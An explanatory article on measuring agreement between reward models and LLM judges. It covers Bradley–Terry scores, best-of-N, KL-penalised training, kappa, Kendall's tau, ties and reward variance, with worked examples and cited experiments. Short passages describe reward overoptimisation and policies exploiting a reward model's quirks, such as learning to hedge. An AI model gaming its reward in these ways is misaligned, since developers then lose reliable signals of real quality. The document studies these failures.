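# Measuring agreement between reward models: pairwise accuracy, rank correlation, top-scored responses and trained policies

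## When do two reward models hold the same preferences?

A reward model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Companies that build large language models (LLMs) use these numbers to choose which of several responses a user sees, and to train the model that writes the responses, which researchers call the policy. An LLM judge, which does much the same job, is a language model prompted or specially trained to read one or more responses and write a verdict, such as which of two is better or a grade out of ten.

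Researchers were training text systems against automatic scores before anyone called those scores reward models. In the 2010s they trained translation and summarisation systems against counts of word overlap with a reference text, and got non-fluent output that scored well (Gehrmann 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*). Reward models fitted to human preferences came from work on game playing and robotics, and spread to text through summarisation. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics, including LLM judges, do the same job but are studied by two research communities that rarely cite each other. At least one benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues 2025), already compares them directly. Most of its prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model with 8 billion parameters came first with a score of 84.1, and Gemini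 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5.

Because many reward models are available, developers often need to know whether two of them are equivalent. That depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two responses they like better than to grade either one, so most reward models learn from pairs. The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

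P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two responses' scores, it gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first response leads by 1 and 88% when it leads by 2. The standard training method, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), gives a language model a final layer that outputs a single number. It then adjusts the whole model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the labelled pairs, which is logistic regression on score differences.

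The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the data cannot determine a constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt and is added to the score of every response. For example, adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt and 7 to the score of every response to another changes none of the predicted probabilities. A high score therefore does not mean that a response is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the training loss determines only which response should score higher than another for the same prompt.

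The constant C(x) has no effect as long as every comparison stays within a prompt. A filter that keeps all responses scoring above 3, whatever the prompt, does depend on it, and so do some ensembles, which combine several reward models into one score. Suppose three models have constants of 0, 10 and 20 on some prompt, while the gaps between responses never exceed 3. The minimum of the three scores then always comes from the first model and the median from the second, so each of these ensembles uses only one model's scores. The mean still reflects all three models, because the constants add the same amount to every response's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the constants of all the models towards a common level.

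Whether comparisons reveal the size of the gap between two responses, as well as its direction, depends on the mistakes raters make. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. If raters always pick the better response, their choices show the order and little else. But if they err in the Bradley–Terry way, more often when two responses are close, the rate of reversals shows how far apart the responses are. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human raters and always marked its higher-scoring response as preferred. The reward models trained on those labels were miscalibrated, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale the models' scores afterwards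 against labels that included the large model's confidence.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that one number per response can explain every comparison. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates this assumption because no three numbers can reproduce the cycle. An LLM judge that compares responses two at a time can also produce such cycles. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that general preference models can represent them, unlike scalar reward models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the raters saw. Two teams could therefore collect unlimited comparisons from the same people and still end up with different reward models if they showed those people different pools of responses.

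### What each use takes from the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking affects which response is kept, so cubing every score, or squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, makes no difference. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) makes the same point about a training method that imitates best-of-N, whose objective stays the same under any strictly increasing function of the rewards. N determines which part of the ranking matters. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the winner behaves like a response at a random quantile of the score distribution, and the average of that quantile is N/(N + 1). This average is two thirds of the way up the distribution for N = 2 and the 99th percentile for N = 99.

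The word "strictly" matters because rounding can turn different scores into ties. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored rewards in a 16-bit format, and on average only 6 to 40% of the rewards for a prompt's pool of responses were distinct. Two copies of one reward model, saved at different precision, could therefore give different top-scored responses only because of how ties are broken.

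Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy itself. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

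π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Take any two responses A and B. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β). The constant C(x) drops out again, but the size of the gap does not: with β = 1, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a lead of 3 multiplies them by 20. So two reward models can rank every response alike and still train different policies.

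A scorer can also supply labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues that needs no reward model during training. DPO takes pairs with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the starting policy π₀. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) in place of the score. A policy trained this way is therefore also an "implicit" reward model, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests such models alongside ordinary ones. The scorer's labels record only the sign of the score difference, so a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 10.

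The scorer may also choose which responses form a pair, and this choice is more sensitive to differences between scorers. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared the chosen–rejected pairs that different reward formulas picked from eight candidates for each of 30,000 inputs. Two formulas that mixed the same signals in slightly different proportions picked the same pair on 97.8% of the inputs where both could form one. Two formulas built on different signals did so on 14.2%.

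The table sets the changes one can make to a reward model against the uses they affect.

| Change to the scores | Bradley–Terry probability | Verdict on a pair (DPO label) | Best-of-N choice | Policy after KL-penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant C(x) for each prompt | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply all scores by a positive number | changes | same | same | changes, unless β grows by the same factor |
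| Apply any strictly increasing function within a prompt | usually changes | same | same | usually changes |

When several reward models are summed, the size of the gaps between their scores matters again, even for best-of-N. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Response A has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each. Response B has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total. Applying a log-sigmoid to each score before summing doesn't change either model's ranking, but it gives A the higher total, and training then multiplies A's odds against B by about 1.8. A reward model that could replace another when used alone may therefore fail to replace it in a sum.

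### Four senses of sameness

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent for a purpose if using either one for that purpose gives the same result. By this definition, "the same preferences" could mean four different things, given the uses above.

Benchmarks come closest to measuring the weakest definition of "the same preferences", *same verdicts on test pairs*. Two reward models meet this definition if they prefer the same response in each pair of a fixed test set. They may still disagree on other pairs, and the policy in use may write responses quite unlike those in the test set.

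Two reward models with the *same order within each prompt* agree on every possible pair of responses to the same prompt. They therefore assign the same DPO labels to given pairs and make the same best-of-N choices. This criterion doesn't apply to a judge with cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because those preferences don't form an order.

*Same choice of best responses* depends only on the top of the ranking, so it is a different requirement rather than a stricter one. Ten responses form 45 pairs. If two scorers differ only in swapping the best two responses, they agree on 44 pairs but choose different winners from the ten. If they share a winner but rank the other nine in opposite orders, they agree on only 9 pairs. Real reward models can be far from both extremes. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three public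 reward models rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. One of them, UltraRM-13B, disagreed with a second model on 31% of pairs and shared its top response on 36% of prompts. It disagreed with the third on 40% of pairs and shared its top response on 20% of prompts. Random choice would give the same top response on 10% of prompts.

*Same trained policy* is, in theory, the strictest sense. If two reward models lead to the same solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the same β and starting policy, then by the formula above their scores can differ only by a constant C(x). Actual training is looser because it stops short of the exact solution and uses only responses that the policy writes. Two reward models might therefore produce nearly the same policy while disagreeing about responses it never writes. Some researchers have looked for a distance between reward functions that bounds how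 much the resulting behaviour can differ.

### Agreement and correctness

Agreement between two scorers doesn't show that either is right. Two measures of harm, overoptimisation and policy regret, address whether a scorer is right, and both need a reference reward, meaning a scorer that the experimenter treats as the truth. Overoptimisation occurs when the score from the reward model in use, the proxy, keeps rising while the reference reward stalls or falls. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) defines policy regret as the share of the attainable reference reward that a developer loses by optimising the proxy instead of the reference, with the policy free to move equally far in both cases.

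Gehrmann's own experiment shows how much agreement between two judges can differ from their accuracy. Several LLMs judged whether a summary was attributable to its source article, a yes-or-no question with human labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer on 89% of items, yet the LLMs in the test were only about 70 to 74% accurate. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the label, so these figures imply that both contradicted the label on between a fifth and a quarter of items. Some of those labels may be wrong, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, but taking the 89% as a sign of accuracy would still have been misleading.

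Measuring agreement is still useful when a team wants to replace an expensive judge with a cheaper one. The team may already have accepted the expensive judge's faults, but it needs to know whether the replacement will change its results. More agreement is better for this purpose, provided the team measures the kind of agreement that matches how it will use the judge.

A second scorer used to check a training reward should make different errors from it, because a checker with the same errors will also give high scores to responses that exploit them. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a larger reward model, but it had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so they added a prompted LLM judge that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles need the same independence, since averaging cancels only the errors that their members do not share.

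## What do pairwise accuracy and rank correlation measure?

Pairwise accuracy is the usual test result for a reward model or an LLM judge. It is the share of response pairs in which the scorer prefers the response labelled as better. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that two scorers order the same way, so it needs no labels. Developers comparing two scorers often have only their accuracies, which don't fully determine how often the two agree.

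### What two accuracies imply about agreement

Suppose two reward models are each right on 80 of 100 labelled pairs, and neither gives ties. They agree on all 100 pairs if they make the same 20 errors, and on 60 if none of their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. In general, two models with accuracies a and b agree on between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b| of the pairs, and on ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) if their errors are independent.

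*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of image classifiers and people, using as a baseline the overlap expected if their errors were independent. Two systems can reach the same accuracy by different strategies, but if they share a strategy, they should fail on the same images. The neural networks shared errors with one another even more consistently than people did with other people. The overlap between networks and people was close to chance in two of the three experiments.

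Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the test pairs, but accuracy depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), agreement between GPT-4 and human verdicts rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two chatbots widened. Almost any two competent scorers will therefore show high agreement on a test set that pairs strong responses with weak ones, but this gives little evidence about close pairs, where they might disagree.

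### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. If two judges each choose the first response half the time, p_e is 0.5. If each chooses it 90% of the time, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

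The result depends on which labels go into the formula. A tester can use the verdicts themselves ("first" or "second") or, as Geirhos and colleagues did, only whether each verdict was right. The table shows both results for two scorers that are each 80% accurate, assuming each picks the first response half the time.

| Agreement | Pairs both get wrong | Kappa on verdicts | Kappa on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
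| 60% | 0% | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 68% | 4% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 20% | 1 | 1 |

Two scorers with independent errors have a kappa of 0.36 on verdicts because both are usually right. Kappa on errors removes that effect, so it is a better measure of whether a second scorer can catch the first one's mistakes.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human labels on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 expert comparisons of chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and a raw agreement of 0.849.

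The raw agreement of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511 cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement only where the human label was not a tie, whereas their kappa uses three labels: first, second and tie. This is why solving the formula for p_e gives (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69, well above the 0.5 that two balanced labels would produce. Norman and colleagues put the chance rate at about one third, as three equally common labels would give. At that rate, a kappa of 0.511 implies a raw agreement of about 0.67 with ties included. So roughly half of the 34-point gap comes from the ties and the other half from the correction for chance.

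The original MT-Bench results are consistent with this interpretation. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties and on 66% when they included them. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the comparisons.

Balanced labels lower the chance rate, as the 0.5 and 0.82 above show, but Norman and colleagues think they raise it and attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to them. Their own work includes an extreme case of imbalance, because the standard loader for another benchmark, RewardBench, puts the correct response first in every pair. A judge that is right 95% of the time then picks the first response 95% of the time, and since the label is always "first", its chance agreement is also 95%. Every judge therefore gets a kappa of exactly zero. Once the researchers randomised the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

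Two judges can also agree often just because both favor the same grade. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six LLM judges graded sequences of software tool calls as 0, 0.5 or 1. When the judges could see the correct sequence, pairs of them gave the same grade 79.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.42. When they couldn't, they agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa rose only to 0.56. The prompt without the correct sequence told judges to give a 1 by default, so much of the extra agreement came from judges giving mostly 1s.

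### Kendall's tau is pairwise agreement on another scale

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same list. Call a pair of responses concordant if both scorers order it the same way and discordant if they order it in opposite ways, and write C and D for the numbers of such pairs. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties, the agreement p is C/(C + D) and the discordant share is 1 − p. So τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An agreement of 50% is a tau of 0, and 80% is a tau of 0.6. Reporting both agreement and tau over the same untied pairs therefore adds no information beyond reporting one of them. If half the verdicts favour the first response, kappa on verdicts is also 2p − 1, so it adds no information either.

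To learn more, a tester has to change the data or the way of counting. Using more responses per prompt shows where the scorers disagree. With two responses, the tau for a prompt can only be 1 or −1. Suppose the average over many prompts is 0.6. The scorers might rank responses identically on 80% of prompts and in reverse order on the other 20%, or they might differ slightly on every prompt. Ten responses per prompt would distinguish these cases. A developer would want to know which is true, since the first suggests that the scorers disagree about a particular kind of request.

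Pooling the pairs from all prompts gives more weight to prompts with more responses. A prompt with ten responses supplies 45 pairs and a prompt with four supplies 6, so the first counts more than seven times as much. Computing tau for each prompt and averaging the results gives every prompt equal weight. Within a prompt, tau treats a swap between the two best responses the same as a swap between the two worst. This is a drawback for best-of-N, and other measures give more weight to the top of the list.

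Spearman's rho starts from the position of each response in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a response's two positions and n is the number of responses, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so one large move lowers it more than several small ones. Suppose one scorer ranks four responses 1, 2, 3, 4. A second scorer swaps the first two and also swaps the last two. A third moves the best response down to third place and leaves the others in order. Each disagrees with the first scorer on two of the six pairs, so both have a tau of 0.33 with it, but rho is 0.6 for the second scorer and 0.4 for the third.

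Rho is usually further from zero than tau, so the two shouldn't be read on the same scale. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had LLM judges rank nine chatbots and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. For two judges, tau was 0.889 and rho was 0.967. For two others, tau was 0.667 and rho was 0.783. A tau of 0.889 over nine systems means that 34 of the 36 pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

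The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. It is sensitive to outliers. In an example from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), adding one extreme point to a noisy set of scores raises Pearson to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82. A high correlation also doesn't mean that two judges give the same grades. If one judge always marks one point lower than another, their correlation is 1 but they never give the same grade. Of the 54 LLM judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human grades, but only 27 of those passed a test based on kappa.

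### Within prompts, across prompts and across systems

All these measures can mislead when a tester pools responses to different prompts. Suppose scorers A and B each score three responses to two prompts:

- Prompt 1: A gives 1, 2, 3 and B gives 3, 2, 1.
- Prompt 2: A gives 11, 12, 13 and B gives 13, 12, 11.

On each prompt the scorers hold exactly opposite preferences. The pooled figures suggest otherwise.

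| Measure | Within each prompt | All six responses pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Kendall's tau | −1 | 0.20 |
| Spearman's rho | −1 | 0.54 |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | 0.95 |

The pooled Pearson correlation is high almost entirely because both scorers give higher numbers on prompt 2. Both average 2 on the first prompt and 12 on the second, so each prompt's mean is 5 away from the overall mean of 7. Over six responses, these differences between prompts contribute 6 × 25 = 150 to the sum of products in the numerator, while the differences within prompts contribute −4. The denominator is 150 + 4, so the correlation is 146/154 = 0.95.

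For reward models, a pooled correlation partly measures the constants C(x), which the preference data don't determine. It can also understate agreement. If B gave 11, 12, 13 on the first prompt and 1, 2, 3 on the second, it would agree with A about how the responses to each prompt compare, but the pooled correlation would be −0.95.

Subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores before correlating them removes the effect of differences between prompts, as does calculating tau for each prompt and averaging the results. Landesberg (2026) did both in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, where GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The pooled correlation between GPT-5's grades and the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after removing the prompt means. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81% in the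 reference scores. Using GPT-5 to pick the best of four responses captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

Machine translation researchers can check for this problem with "sentinel" metrics, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes as scoring a translation from only the source sentence or only a reference translation. Sentinels give every translation of a sentence the same score, so they can't help choose between translations, and a sound evaluation should rank them near the bottom. Pooling scores across sentences can reward a sentinel for predicting which sentences are hard to translate. A 2024 study cited in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) found that pooling can make comparisons between metrics unfair.

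With the policy held fixed, a correlation across prompts measures whether two scorers agree about which prompts the policy answers well. This agreement matters to a developer who discards every response below a fixed score or sends prompts with poor answers to a stronger model, but it does not matter for best-of-N.

Leaderboards depend on a third comparison, between rankings of whole systems. The tester combines each scorer's verdicts over many prompts into a ranking of chatbots, then compares the rankings. Much of the disagreement about individual responses can cancel out. Suppose one chatbot is better on every prompt, and a scorer picks it only 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of 100 verdicts will favour the better chatbot about 97% of the time.

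Han and Kim tested this by having five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Kappa with the human votes was only 0.05 to 0.30. It was low partly because each comparison had just one voter, and because the researchers had excluded votes for a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Yet the tau between the judges' and voters' system rankings ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 and a tau of 0.89, so most of its disagreements with voters canceled out.

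GPT-6 Luna's errors didn't average out, and its tau was only 0.17. It favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than the voters did, and averaging can't remove a bias towards particular systems. Before collecting the data, Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. They also point out that nine systems are too few to reveal much. Every judge's tau, even Luna's, was within the range that randomly placed errors could have produced, and Luna's bias only became clear in a separate comparison by provider.

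A scorer can be among the worst at judging individual pairs and among the best at ranking chatbots. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tested reward models and judges against human votes on 20 chatbots. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest pairwise accuracy in the paper's table, 56.6%. But its ranking of the chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, higher than the 0.93 of Athene-RM-70B, which was 66.6% accurate on pairs. A simple verbosity baseline had a higher pairwise accuracy than the Skywork model, 59.8%, and a Spearman correlation of only 0.34. Which of these measures best predicts the quality of a trained policy has to be tested separately.

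### Ties and equally good answers

The formulas above assume there are no ties. Reward models with continuous scores rarely produce ties, but judges and people often do. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, expert scores tied on 53% of English–German pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. A metric that prompted GPT-4 for a grade tied on 70% of pairs, while COMET-22, a trained neural metric, tied on 1.3%.

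Tau has several versions for data with ties, and the choice of version can change which metric scores higher. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, so it correctly ties the first four but swaps the best two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so it orders the best two correctly but also orders the four that people tied. The first metric is wrong about one of the 15 pairs and the second about six. If tau drops the pairs that people tied, the first metric scores 0.78 and the second scores 1. Tau-b, a common variant that adjusts the denominator for ties, gives them 0.78 and 0.77.

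To fix this, they treat "equal" as a third possible verdict and calculate the share of pairs that the metric gets right. The first metric scores 93% and the second 60%. As before, doubling the share and subtracting one gives the matching version of tau.

Dropping ties can also raise a metric's average correlation when the metric fails to distinguish between translations. If it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, most versions of tau are undefined for that sentence, and evaluators usually leave it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets, which left some sentences with only ties. Those sentences were excluded, and the metric's average correlation rose by a large margin.

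Many of a judge's ties come from how it grades. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could choose any grade from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it tied 66.5% of the pairs within a prompt. The reference scores tied only 16.1%. When GPT-5 gave different grades, it ordered the responses correctly 67.6% of the time, but counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5 could often tell apart responses it had graded equally. When Landesberg asked it directly which response was better in 7,000 pairs, including 500 deliberately easy ones, its ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and its agreement with the reference, with ties counted as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

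A reward model's continuous score puts all responses in a strict order, including those that are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has singles and doubles events. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

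Pairs of equally good responses limit how much agreement one should expect. Two reward models might always prefer the better response when there is one, on a test set where 40% of the pairs contain equally good responses. If each model orders those pairs arbitrarily and independently of the other, the models agree on half of them. Their overall agreement is then 60% + 20% = 80%, and tau is 0.6, even though they never disagree when one response is better.

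Viswanathan and colleagues therefore replace accuracy with two measures. Let u be the true quality of a response, which takes a limited number of levels, and let ε be a difference in reward too small to matter. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b)),

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b)).

Discriminative ability measures how reliably the model separates better responses from worse ones, and specificity measures how reliably it treats equally good responses as tied. Raising ε improves specificity but reduces discriminative ability. Suppose the levels of quality are one unit apart in reward, and the model adds uniform noise of up to half a unit in either direction. With ε = 0, the model separates neighbouring levels perfectly but has a specificity of zero. The average of the two measures peaks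 at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Sorting the scores into groups, with cut-offs midway between the levels, would make both measures perfect.

The levels for a real prompt are unknown, so the researchers estimate them. They run each response through the reward model four times, randomly switching off a small part of the network, and use the spread of the results to measure how uncertain the score is. They then group responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount, ε, and replace each score with the rank of its group. They tried this on the part of the *RewardBench 2* benchmark where prompts have several correct answers, setting ε to 10% of the spread of scores for the prompt.

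| Reward model | Discriminative ability: raw | After grouping | Specificity: raw | After grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

All four raw models were good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they gave different scores to equally good answers more than half the time. Grouping improved specificity but made the models worse at telling right from wrong, much worse in GRM's case. GRM fell from 83.3% to 35.3% on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to a prompt to outscore every wrong one.

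Disagreement between reward models about equally good answers can matter, because a reward model's preference among such answers may follow a pattern, such as favoring a certain tone, that a policy can learn. Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this by training a reward model on pairs of which 80% rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge in nearly every sentence and became worse at following instructions. With grouped scores, the policy hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions. Two reward models that differ only in how they order equally good answers might therefore produce noticeably different policies.

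The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four public reward models and tested the resulting models on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, with Skywork V2 and a strong KL penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one training run collapsed, but the runs varied too much for the drop to count as significant.

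## Can two reward models rank every response alike and still train different policies?

Yes. Training responds to the gaps between scores, and a ranking doesn't record them. Without its normalising constant Z(x), the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β).

Suppose the starting policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third, and β is 0.5. Model 1 scores them 0, 1 and 2. Model 2 scores them 0, 1.9 and 2.

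| Response | Model 1: score | exp(score/β) | New probability | Model 2: score | exp(score/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 1 | 7.4 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 44.7 | 0.45 |
| Best | 2 | 54.6 | 0.87 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.54 |

The models order all three pairs alike, so their pairwise agreement is 100%, their tau is 1, and best-of-N selects the same response with either model. But the policy trained on Model 2 produces the middle response almost four times as often as the policy trained on Model 1. If Model 1 were the reference reward, the policy trained on it would average 1.85 and the policy trained on Model 2 would average 1.53, compared with 1 before training.

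A lower β can narrow the difference. With β = 0.05, Model 2's policy is about (0.00, 0.12, 0.88), close to Model 1's. But developers normally use one β for every prompt. If Model 2 scored the responses to another prompt 0, 1 and 2, a β of 0.05 would put nearly all the probability on the response scored 2.

Training would end at these policies if it ran to completion. Most runs stop well before that, so how fast a reward model moves the policy also matters.

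### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how long training takes to raise the reference reward by a given amount. They focus on reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt:

Var = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

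Here r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt, and y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. The right-hand form shows that reward variance measures the typical gap in score between responses the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a reward model can have any accuracy with almost any variance.

The link to speed is easiest to see in a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. Gradient ascent on the average score changes the logit of response y at the rate

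π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)).

Hardly any logit changes when all the likely responses score close to the average, because the bracket is near zero for those responses and π(y | x) is near zero for the rest.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary language models, which build responses token by token. If V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, then the time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). This holds for both the reference reward and the reward model's own score. Dividing every score gap by 1,000 divides V by a million, which makes the lower bound on training time 100 times as large. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

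Their next theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that is almost entirely wrong. The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, so training can take arbitrarily long. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and can rank all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible responses, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with it still raises the reference reward within a time roughly inversely proportional to the good response's starting probability. For best-of-N, however, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

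The best reward model can also depend on the starting policy. Razin and colleagues construct two reward models that each give a high score to a different good response and a low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes generates the response favored by the first model, but almost never the one favored by the second, learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The result is reversed for a policy with the opposite probabilities.

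The last two theorems hold only for tabular policies, where raising the probability of one response does not also raise the probability of similar ones. All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

### What the experiments separate

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against six reward models and used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference. They trained five of the reward models themselves, on different mixtures of response pairs from the starting policy ("on-policy") and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset ("off-policy"). They made the sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. They then normalized each model's scores using a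 single mean and standard deviation across all prompts, so the gaps between scores stayed small on the shrunken half.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
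| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself (the reference) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt (here two) and compares each one's score with the average of the others. The shrunken ArmoRM raised the reference reward much more slowly than less accurate models. During roughly the first full pass through the prompts, one of the trained reward models raised it more than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was the reference. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect models levelled off sooner, and their reference reward could fall. Policies trained on accurate models also moved less from the starting policy to reach a given reference reward.

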